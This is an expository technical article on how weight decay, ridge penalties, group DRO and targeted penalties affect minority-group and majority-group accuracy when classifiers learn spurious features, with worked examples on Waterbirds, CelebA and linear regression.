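# Penalising spurious features: effects on minority-group and majority-group accuracy

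## Groups, spurious features and penalties

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in most of the training data but not everywhere. In the usual illustration, most waterbirds in a photograph collection have water behind them, so a classifier can do well by recognising water, but it then mislabels a mallard in a forest. A core feature, such as the bird itself, predicts the label whatever the background. One remedy is to add a training penalty for relying on spurious features. Raising that penalty often improves accuracy on some examples and worsens it on others, and the size of each effect depends a good deal on how accuracy is measured.

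Researchers group examples by their label and their value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups. The group with the lowest accuracy can change as the penalty changes, so the worst-group accuracies before and after a rise may belong to different groups.

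### Two datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. CelebA contains 202,599 celebrity photographs annotated for hair colour, gender and other attributes. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. The counts below come from *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024). The training totals and the sizes of the smallest groups match those in Sagawa and colleagues (2019).

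| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training data | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
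| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

In the Waterbirds training set, a rule based on the background alone labels 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) correctly, but it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong.

Gender is a much weaker clue to hair colour in CelebA than background is to bird type in Waterbirds. About 2% of the men in CelebA's training set are blond, against 24% of the women, so a classifier given only gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond". Gender matters mainly when the hair itself is hard to judge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured the association between label and spurious feature with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). They found 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.31 for CelebA.

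### ERM, group DRO and the penalised loss

Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from the true label. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is ordinary training: it minimises the average loss over the training examples. Sorting the examples into groups does not alter that average, but it does show where the weight lies. If L_g is the average loss in group g, and the group has n_g of the n training examples, ERM minimises

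sum over all groups of (n_g / n) × L_g

In this sum, landbirds on land have a weight of 73% and waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. A change to the model that lowers the loss on landbirds on land by 0.01 therefore lowers the sum even if it raises the loss on waterbirds on land by 0.6. This trade-off is one reason ERM can leave worst-group accuracy low. It is not the only reason, because a large network can often fit every training example and drive all four losses close to zero. The trade-off then matters only when something, such as a strong penalty, prevents the perfect fit.

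Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the weighted sum with the largest of the group losses:

maximum over all groups of L_g

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it while that group's loss is high, so training concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The objective no longer depends on group size. Unlike ERM, the algorithm requires someone to label the spurious feature in every training example.

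A penalty can join either objective. The penalised loss is

L(θ) + λ × R(θ)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the model, L for the ERM or group DRO loss, R for the penalty and λ for the penalty strength. At λ = 0 only the loss remains. As λ grows, it pays the model to use a feature only if the loss saved exceeds λ times the penalty incurred. At very large values the penalty swamps the loss, and the classifier stops being much of a classifier.

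In weight decay, the most familiar case, R is the sum of the squared weights. Sagawa and colleagues give 0.0001 as the default λ for ResNet-50, the image network used in many of these experiments. *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises the size of the features computed in the network's last layer, using two norms with a separate λ for each. Both penalties are general because they use no information about which feature is spurious. A targeted penalty penalises the model for relying on a named spurious feature, usually with the help of group labels.

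The value of λ means little outside its own formula. Sagawa and colleagues used 0.1 as a strong weight-decay setting on CelebA, while Wen and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 0.001 for one of their two penalty strengths. These values multiply different quantities, so comparing them does not show which penalty is stronger.

### Three meanings of "minority"

Papers on this subject variously use "minority" to mean a group with few training examples, all the examples of a rare class, or the groups in which the spurious feature is misleading. This causes little confusion on Waterbirds, because the two small groups are also the two in which the background suggests the wrong bird type. Waterbirds on water can still cause confusion, because they are a large group within the rarer class.

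In CelebA, which groups count as minorities depends on the meaning of "minority". Blond men are a minority in every sense. Blond women have the rare label, but the training set contains 22,880 of them, and their gender is evidence for the correct label. Non-blond women are the largest group, but their gender is mildly misleading because being a woman raises the odds of blond hair.

Yang and colleagues separate these effects with Bayes' theorem. They treat an image x as a combination of core features and an attribute a, such as gender, and split the probability of a label y into three factors:

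P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor represents the evidence from the core features, here the hair, and the middle factor represents the spurious correlation. P(y) is how common the label is, which for blond hair is 0.15 regardless of who is in the picture.

The training counts give a rough value for the middle factor if the core features are ignored. Men make up 5.7% of blond faces but 42% of all faces, so the factor is 0.14 for blond men. The same calculation gives 1.6 for blond women. The rarity of the blond label therefore lowers the probability of the right answer for both groups, while gender lowers it by a further factor of seven for blond men and raises it for blond women.

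Measured accuracies are consistent with this. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CelebA with ERM. Its worst-group accuracy was 34.5%, its average accuracy 95.5%, and its unweighted mean accuracy across the four groups 77.7%. If blond men are the worst group, these figures and the test counts above imply an accuracy of about 79% on blond women and 98% on non-blond faces. Accuracy on blond women is thus almost 20 points lower than on the common class, and accuracy on blond men is another 45 points lower. ERM does have trouble with the rare class, but blond women are clearly not its worst group.

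Papers differ on which groups they call minorities. Wen and colleagues call both blond groups minorities and both non-blond groups majorities. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reserves the term for blond men, as does *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), which counts blond women among the majority groups. The choice affects how one reads a result. Suppose a penalty raises accuracy on both blond women and blond men. Weaker reliance on gender cannot fully explain this, because gender was helping the model classify blond women correctly. A general shift towards answering "blond" would also raise accuracy on both groups, but it would lower accuracy on non-blond faces.

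### The arithmetic of average accuracy

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the data, just as ERM does with the losses. At CelebA's training proportions, blond faces are 14.9% of the total and non-blond faces 85.1%. One point of accuracy lost on the non-blond faces lowers the average by 0.85 points, and it takes a gain of 5.7 points on the blond faces to make that good:

85.1 / 14.9 = 5.7

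For blond men alone, the ratio is far more extreme. Doubling their accuracy from 45% to 90% raises the average by less than 0.4 points. If only blond men gained, a one-point drop in accuracy on non-blond faces would cancel a rise from 0% to 100% for blond men. The average can therefore stay steady while accuracy on blond men changes greatly, and any fall in the average almost entirely reflects lower accuracy on the other groups.

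In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) add synthetic images of under-represented kinds to the training data and then retrain the last layer on a balanced synthetic set. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. The worst group, blond men, makes up 0.9% of the test set, so its 41-point gain adds less than 0.4 points to the average. Accuracy on the remaining faces must have fallen by nearly six points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for.

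Worst-group accuracy has a different weakness, which is noise. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For one ERM model with a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Differences of two or three points between methods, or between neighbouring values of λ, may be due to chance alone.

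### Two ways of computing an average

Not everyone uses the same weights when averaging accuracy over the groups. Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, so that the rare groups would contain enough images to measure. The groups with misleading backgrounds therefore make up 5% of the training set but exactly half of the test set. A raw average over the test images measures accuracy when the background carries no information about the bird.

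To describe the training distribution instead, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Seo and Han do the same for Waterbirds and call the result "adjusted" average accuracy. Yang and colleagues define average accuracy as accuracy over all samples and use "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which corresponds to Seo and Han's "unbiased" accuracy. The meaning of "adjusted" in a table heading therefore depends on the paper's definition.

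The choice can reverse a conclusion. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports Waterbirds accuracy by group for a model trained with ERM and for one trained with equal sampling from all four groups. The bottom row of this table weights Kumar's group accuracies by each group's share of the training data.

| | ERM | Equal sampling of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 96.8% |
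| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Raw test average | 85.8% | 92.3% |
| Average at training proportions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Equal sampling appears to raise the raw average accuracy by 6.5 points with no drawback, but the same two models show a loss of 1.7 points when the groups are weighted by their training proportions. Kumar ran each model only once, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the reversal comes from the group weights and not from chance in training. The problem hardly arises on CelebA, where blond faces make up 13.3% of the test set and 14.9% of the training set.

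Differences in how papers average accuracy are most misleading in results tables that combine figures from several papers. Wen and colleagues list an average of 97.1% for ERM on Waterbirds, a baseline they took from earlier work, and 89.5% for ERM with their own penalty. Most of this gap is more likely due to a difference in averaging than to the penalty, because 97.1% is typical of averages weighted by the group proportions in the training set, and the ERM model that Wen and colleagues themselves trained with weight decay also averaged only 89.7%. Their penalty lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points relative to that model, which came from the same set of experiments.

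## Weight decay and ridge penalties

Weight decay penalises large weights regardless of which features they apply to, and it often increases a model's reliance on spurious features. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1. A model that can make nearly the same predictions from two correlated features therefore incurs a smaller penalty by using both, even if one of them is spurious.

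### A two-feature example

The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model outputs a weighted sum of the features and training minimises the average squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights. Suppose a core feature x and a spurious feature y each equal +1 or −1 equally often, their correlation is α, and the label equals x. A model with core weight a and spurious weight b outputs ax + by, so its output always equals the label when a = 1 and b = 0.

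The majority groups are the examples with x = y, which make up (1 + α)/2 of the data. For α = 0.9 that is 95%, the same as the share of Waterbirds training images in which the background matches the bird. If the label is +1, the output is a + b on a majority example and a − b on a minority example. Write M and m for these two outputs. Since a² + b² = (M² + m²)/2, the penalised loss is

(1 + α)/2 × (1 − M)² + (1 − α)/2 × (1 − m)² + τ/2 × (M² + m²)

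where τ is the penalty strength. M and m appear in separate terms, so each can be minimised on its own:

M = (1 + α)/(1 + α + τ)

m = (1 − α)/(1 − α + τ)

The penalty pulls both outputs towards zero with equal strength. The squared error pulls them towards the correct value of 1, but majority examples make up 95% of its weight. With α = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the majority output is 0.95 and the minority output is 0.50. At τ = 1, they fall to 0.66 and 0.09.

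The weights themselves tell the same story. Without a penalty the spurious weight is zero. At τ = 0.1 the core weight has fallen to 0.73 and the spurious weight has risen to 0.23. The ratio of spurious to core weight is

b/a = ατ/(τ + 1 − α²)

which starts at zero and climbs towards α as the penalty grows. This limit is a case of a general rule. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a paper on regressions fitted to the internal activations of neural networks, notes that under a very large ridge penalty the weights become proportional to each feature's covariance with the target. Here those covariances are 1 for the core feature and α for the spurious one. A strong enough penalty thus weights features by how well each predicts the label alone, and ignores the fact that y adds nothing once x is known.

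### Bombari and Mondelli's measure

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend this analysis to many core features, many spurious features and noisy labels. To measure how much spurious correlation a model has learned, they imagine taking a picture of a boat on a blue background, swapping the boat for an unrelated object and keeping the background. If the output still varies with the original label, the background must be responsible. Their measure is

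C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)

where g is the original label, f is the model's output, y is the original spurious part of the input and x̃ is a core part drawn independently of everything else. A model that ignores y has C = 0. In the two-feature example, C is α times the spurious weight.

With no penalty and more examples than features, the expected value of C is zero. The fitted weights then equal the true weights plus an error that comes only from label noise, and this error has no systematic direction. A penalty introduces a systematic error. The paper's Theorem 1 gives its size for normally distributed features, when the number of examples n is large and in proportion to the number of features. With high probability, C is close to

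θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

Here θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, I is the identity matrix and P keeps only the spurious features. The effective penalty strength τ depends on the λ in the training loss through

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) × trace of (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ

Limited data makes τ larger than λ. With 800 features and 2,000 examples, τ is at most 1.67 times λ, and the two converge as the number of examples grows.

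For one core and one spurious feature, the formula gives C = α²τ/((1 + τ)² − α²). A dataset of hundreds of independent pairs, each with correlation α, gives the same value, so the small example represents many larger problems. The values below are for α = 0.9.

| τ | Majority output | Minority output | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious/core ratio | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
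| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

C rises, peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), which is 0.44 here, and then falls towards zero. It falls because C is a covariance, which shrinks when the whole output shrinks, and at τ = 10 both weights are below a tenth. The ratio of spurious to core weight is still rising at that point, so the fall is not a recovery. Dividing C by the standard deviation of the output gives a correlation, which does not depend on scale and rises throughout, from 0.27 at τ = 0.1 to 0.54 at τ = 1 and 0.60 at τ = 10.

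For a classifier that answers according to the sign of the output, only the ratio of the two weights matters, because halving both changes no answers. In the noiseless example the minority output stays above zero at every τ, so such a classifier would make no mistakes. The penalty lowers minority accuracy once something disturbs the core feature. If each reading of x has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5 at test time but not in training, accuracy with no penalty is 97.7% in every group. At τ = 0.1 it is 99.6% in the majority groups and 92% in the minority groups, and at τ = 1 it is nearly 100% in the majority groups and 69% in the minority groups. The penalty raises majority accuracy and lowers minority accuracy even though it contains no information about groups.

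### Why tuning on average loss does not help

Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper bounds on the size of C. The first is the strength of the covariance between core and spurious features. If they are unrelated, there is no spurious correlation to learn. The second falls in proportion to 1/τ and reflects shrinkage when the penalty is large. The third grows in proportion to τ and matters most when the penalty is small. It is large when the core features nearly determine the spurious ones, and when the spurious features vary mainly along a few directions. For α = 0.9, the third bound is 4.3τ, which is 0.43 at τ = 0.1, about twice the true value of C.

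Bombari and Mondelli treat a feature as simple when a few directions account for most of its variation. A plain blue background is simple in this sense because its pixels all change together. They tested the idea on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, by "whitening" the backgrounds to different degrees, which evens out the variation across directions. At a fixed penalty, more whitening lowered C. It also raised the test loss, because backgrounds help to tell boats from trucks as long as the test photographs resemble the training ones.

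The same conflict affects the choice of λ. In the noiseless example any penalty only does harm, but real datasets are finite and have noisy labels, so a small penalty reduces the test loss by making the fitted weights less sensitive to noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that as λ increases from zero, the test loss first falls and eventually rises. If the core features are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, and there is enough data, C is still rising at the λ that minimises the test loss. Tuning λ on a validation set drawn from the training distribution therefore leads to a penalty that leaves some reliance on the spurious features, and a slightly larger penalty would increase that reliance.

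In a dataset of many pairs with α = 0.9, their proof places the best τ below 0.1, while C keeps rising until τ reaches 0.44. However, if the label noise has variance 0.25, the proof requires about a thousand examples per feature in this case. This condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary, because the same pattern appeared with much smaller samples in their experiments on simulated data and on coloured handwritten digits. In both, the test loss fell while C rose over a range of λ around 0.1.

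### Large models behave as if already penalised

Switching the penalty off would work in linear regression with plentiful data, but not in large neural networks. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network with more parameters than training examples and found that C was substantial even with λ close to zero.

Their explanation uses a random features model. This is a two-layer network whose first layer consists of fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second. When the first layer is much wider than the number of examples, they prove that the model's predictions match those of ordinary linear regression with a ridge penalty of

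(2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) × λ/μ₁²

Here d is the number of core features and also the number of spurious features, n is the number of examples, and p is the width of the first layer. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the sizes of the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function, which is applied to each unit's input. The first term does not contain λ, so it remains when λ is zero.

The extra penalty comes from the non-linear parts of the network's activations. The solution to a ridge regression depends on a table of similarities between training examples, and the ridge penalty adds a constant to the table's diagonal, where each example is compared with itself. In a very wide random network, the non-linear parts of the activations are almost unrelated from one example to the next, so they also add a constant to the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. The size of this effect depends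 on the activation function. In a simulation with 800 features and 2,000 examples, the tanh function gave an implicit penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive C at λ = 0, while a nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and a C close to zero.

A less exact argument covers a wider range of models. Large models can fit the training data in many ways, and training tends to find a fit with small weights. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a linear example in which using the spurious feature lets a model fit the data perfectly with smaller weights. In the experiments in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), making models larger raised the worst-group test error while lowering the average error. The theorem about random features does not cover networks that train their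 first layer, so for these it is only an analogy. Still, it is probably wrong to describe a large network trained with λ = 0 as having "no weight decay".

### When a penalty reduces reliance

So far the core feature has been a perfect guide to the label. If the model sees it only through noise, the penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose the training data contain x plus an independent error of variance s² in place of x itself. The ratio of spurious to core weight becomes

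b/a = α(s² + τ)/(1 − α² + τ)

The ratio still tends to α under a very strong penalty, but it no longer starts at zero, because using y to correct for the noise in the core feature improves even an unpenalised model. If s² is greater than 1 − α² (0.19 for α = 0.9), the ratio starts above α and the penalty lowers it. With α = 0.9 and s² = 0.5, it falls from 2.4 without a penalty to 1.1 at τ = 1. When the core feature is this noisy, an unpenalised model gets most minority examples wrong, and a strong penalty improves its accuracy on them.

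The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the features. Yao, Xi and colleagues prove in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) that multiplying a feature by a factor ε has the same effect as dividing its penalty by ε². Halving the scale of a spurious feature therefore quadruples its penalty, which lowers the noise threshold in the example from 0.19 to 0.05. General penalties favour spurious features that are large and tightly correlated with a clean core feature. They can be useful when the spurious features are small or the core feature is noisy.

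Yao and colleagues tested ridge penalties on GOOD-Motif, a set of artificial graphs in which a small motif determines the label and the rest of the graph predicts it only in training. They froze a network trained without labels, fitted a linear classifier to its outputs and varied the classifier's ridge penalty over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy on graphs without the training correlation was low under the strongest penalties, peaked at a fairly weak one and fell again as the penalty weakened further. They attribute the final drop to the classifier being freer to fit the spurious feature. That would be consistent with a noisy core feature, although they did not measure the noise.

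*Pretty Linear Liars* points out that ridge regression also limits the weight on a feature that barely varies. Without the penalty, that weight can be very large if the feature's covariance with the target is not small relative to its variance. This protects against low-variance features that happen to correlate with the label, but photographic backgrounds vary a lot.

### Weight decay in image networks

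The best-known evidence from deep networks is older than this theory. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on a large image collection and trained them further on Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared the default weight decay of 0.0001 with much stronger settings, 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, and with stopping early, after a single pass through the data. Standard training ran for 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. They tried each setting with both ERM and group DRO.

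| Dataset | Setting | Objective | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | ERM | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Default | Group DRO | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | ERM | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | Group DRO | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
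| Waterbirds | Early stopping | ERM | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | Group DRO | 93.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Default | ERM | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Default | Group DRO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | ERM | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | Group DRO | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | ERM | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
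| CelebA | Early stopping | Group DRO | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Under ERM, strong weight decay cut worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. Average accuracy was then 95.7%, barely above the 95% that a classifier would get by using only the background. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Under group DRO, the same penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 86.7% on CelebA.

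Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by splitting test accuracy into training accuracy and the generalisation gap, the amount by which accuracy drops between training and test. With default weight decay, models trained with either objective fit nearly every training example, so group DRO has almost no high-loss group to improve. The poor worst-group test accuracy comes entirely from the generalisation gap, because the network has memorised the rare training images without learning to classify new ones.

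Strong weight decay prevents memorisation, which narrows the gap. It also rules out a perfect fit, so the objective decides which examples to give up. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group training accuracy fell by 64 points while the gap narrowed by 26, for a net loss of 39. On CelebA the two effects nearly cancelled, at 60 and 56 points. Group DRO kept its worst-group training accuracy above 93% on both datasets, so it lost little and gained most of the benefit of a narrower gap. On CelebA it gave up 7 points in training and narrowed the gap by 52. (The worst group in training need not be the worst at test, so these splits are approximate.)

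Some of the gap between training and test accuracy remains even under a strong penalty, and it is wider for small groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so that smaller groups get a larger term. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point.

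The same pattern was more extreme with early stopping, where ERM's worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.0% and 88.3% for group DRO. ERM does so badly partly because networks often learn spurious features first. In an experiment on coloured handwritten digits in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), the network's output followed colour almost exclusively during the first two passes through the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a spurious feature is learned faster early in training when it is both common in the data and stronger than the core feature. Stopping after one pass can therefore leave a network that has learned little besides the spurious feature.

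### How far the 2019 results go

The main weakness of the weight-decay comparison is that the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, changed along with the penalty. Sagawa and colleagues found that strong penalties made training unstable unless they also lowered the learning rate, so they cut it a hundredfold on Waterbirds and tenfold on CelebA. The title of a later paper, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), suggests that the learning rate may well matter by itself. If large rates reduce reliance on spurious features, part of ERM's fall on Waterbirds may be due to the smaller rate. The contrast between ERM and group DRO under strong weight decay is more reliable because both used the same rate.

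The theory is also harder to apply to ResNet-50 because, unlike ridge regression, it uses batch normalisation. This rescales the signals inside the network and so largely cancels a uniform shrinking of the weights that feed into the normalisation. Weight decay in those layers acts partly by changing how fast the network learns, which is why Sagawa and colleagues had to adjust the learning rate.

Strong weight decay did not help everywhere. Sagawa and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The researchers tried seven penalties between 0.01 and 10, and none improved on the default of no penalty. Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but left ERM's at 66.0%. The results support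 the claim that preventing a perfect fit helps when the objective protects the worst group, but not that regularisation always improves worst-group accuracy. The best way of preventing a perfect fit also varied between networks.

Even with tuning, ERM did much worse than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues searched over three penalty strengths and the stopping time, and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO.

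A low worst-group accuracy may mean that the network never learned the core feature, or that it learned the feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) distinguishes these cases by refitting the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. Yao and colleagues applied this kind of test to GOOD-Motif. After ten passes through the data, the refitted classifier was already 87.5% accurate, while the original ERM classifier's accuracy rose only from 35.4% to 73.0% over all of training. The core feature was available early, but the last layer underused it. If the same holds for image networks, weight decay under ERM may do harm mainly by affecting how the last layer weighs the features, as in the ridge example, which would make the harm easy to repair.

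### A sweep of weight decay in 2025

A more recent experiment found that weight decay had a strong effect in a setting where it mostly seems to help. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) studied methods that use masks to mark the irrelevant part of each training image. Most of these methods combine ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to the masked pixels. One test used DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit in training but is random at test time. ERM with no penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%, while a well-known masking method, "right for the right reasons", reached 85.4%.

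Ghitu and colleagues then varied the share of training images with masks. They were surprised that accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay, so they varied the weight decay too. On DecoyMNIST, accuracy for four of the methods dropped quickly as weight decay moved away from its tuned value in either direction, regardless of the share of masked images. They suggest that weight decay may have been the main source of robustness in many earlier methods, or at least an indispensable part of it. The exception was their own method, Cert-R4, which bounds the model's sensitivity over a whole range of changes to the masked pixels. They had tuned it without weight decay, and adding some made little difference. Its accuracy collapsed only when no image had a mask.

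Too little weight decay was as harmful as too much, which is hard to reconcile with the simple ridge example, in which any penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. One explanation, from Ghitu and colleagues, is that the older targeted penalties control the model's sensitivity only at the training images, and weight decay smooths the model so that this control extends to similar images. They add that weight decay also makes core features harder to learn, which would account for the decline at high weight decay.

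The size of the patch may also matter. A classifier needs large weights to rely on a few corner pixels, but it can use the digit through small weights on many pixels. Weight decay would then penalise reliance on the patch more than reliance on the digit. This would not apply to a Waterbirds background, which fills most of the picture. The sweep gives mixed evidence on the effect of weight decay alone. In runs where no image had a mask, and the targeted penalty was therefore inactive, Cert-R4 failed at every level of weight decay, which suggests that weight decay alone was not enough. For the four other methods, however, the share of images with masks made no difference, which suggests that most of the effect came from weight decay.

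On DecoyDERM, a similar test with photographs of skin lesions, masks mattered somewhat more, but weight decay still had a large effect on "right for the right reasons" and one related method. Ghitu and colleagues warn that in networks with many parameters, the weight-decay term can grow so large that the targeted penalty has almost no effect on training. Anyone comparing targeted methods therefore needs to tune weight decay separately for each, or the comparison may mostly reflect which method got the better value.

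## Penalties aimed at a known spurious feature

Weight decay treats core and spurious features alike. If the spurious feature is known and labelled in the training data, a penalty can apply to that feature alone. In the two-feature example, this penalty undoes the harm that ridge regression does to the minority groups, but it lowers the model's output on the majority groups.

### The two-feature example with a targeted penalty

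Keep the correlation at α = 0.9 and the ridge strength at τ = 1, and add γb² to the loss, where b is the spurious weight and γ is the strength of the targeted penalty. The loss is then smallest at

a = (1 + τ + γ − α²)/D

b = ατ/D

where a is the core weight and D = (1 + τ)(1 + τ + γ) − α². The accuracies below assume the same test-time error in the core feature as in the ridge example.

| γ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority output | Minority output | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
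|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 100.0% | 68.7% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

As γ grows, the spurious weight b shrinks and the core weight rises to partly compensate. The gap between the majority and minority outputs is 2b. Since b is positive for every finite γ, the two outputs approach 0.50 from opposite sides and never cross.

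As γ increases, average accuracy rises until about γ = 1 and then declines. It rises at first because, at γ = 0, the ridge penalty has pushed reliance on the spurious feature above the level that maximises average accuracy. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases minority-group accuracy by 19 points and lowers majority-group accuracy by 0.2 points. Raising it from 1 to infinity adds another 10 points in the minority groups and lowers majority-group accuracy by 2 points. Without a ridge penalty, b is zero for any γ, so the targeted penalty has no effect.

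### Matching distributions

A deep network has no single weight for the background, so a targeted penalty has to measure the network's reliance on the background in another way. Earlier work often used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions by finding the function, within some family, whose average differs most between them. If the family is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The penalty might be the MMD between the distributions of a network's features for images with land and water backgrounds.

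*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that which distributions to compare depends on how the data arose. In MultiNLI, annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. Among sentences with the same label, a good model's output should therefore be independent of words such as "never", so the penalty should compare distributions within each label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. If an outside factor, such as the type of product, then produces the spurious correlation, the penalty should compare the overall distributions instead.

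On MultiNLI, the within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. A constant output perfectly satisfies any penalty of this kind, and at the highest strengths of the within-label penalty the model gave every input the same label, so worst-group accuracy was zero.

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) also compares overall distributions, but first reweights the data so that label and spurious feature are unrelated. Each example gets the weight P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where y is its label and v its spurious feature. In the standard Waterbirds training set, this weight would be about 15 for a waterbird on land and 0.8 for a landbird on land.

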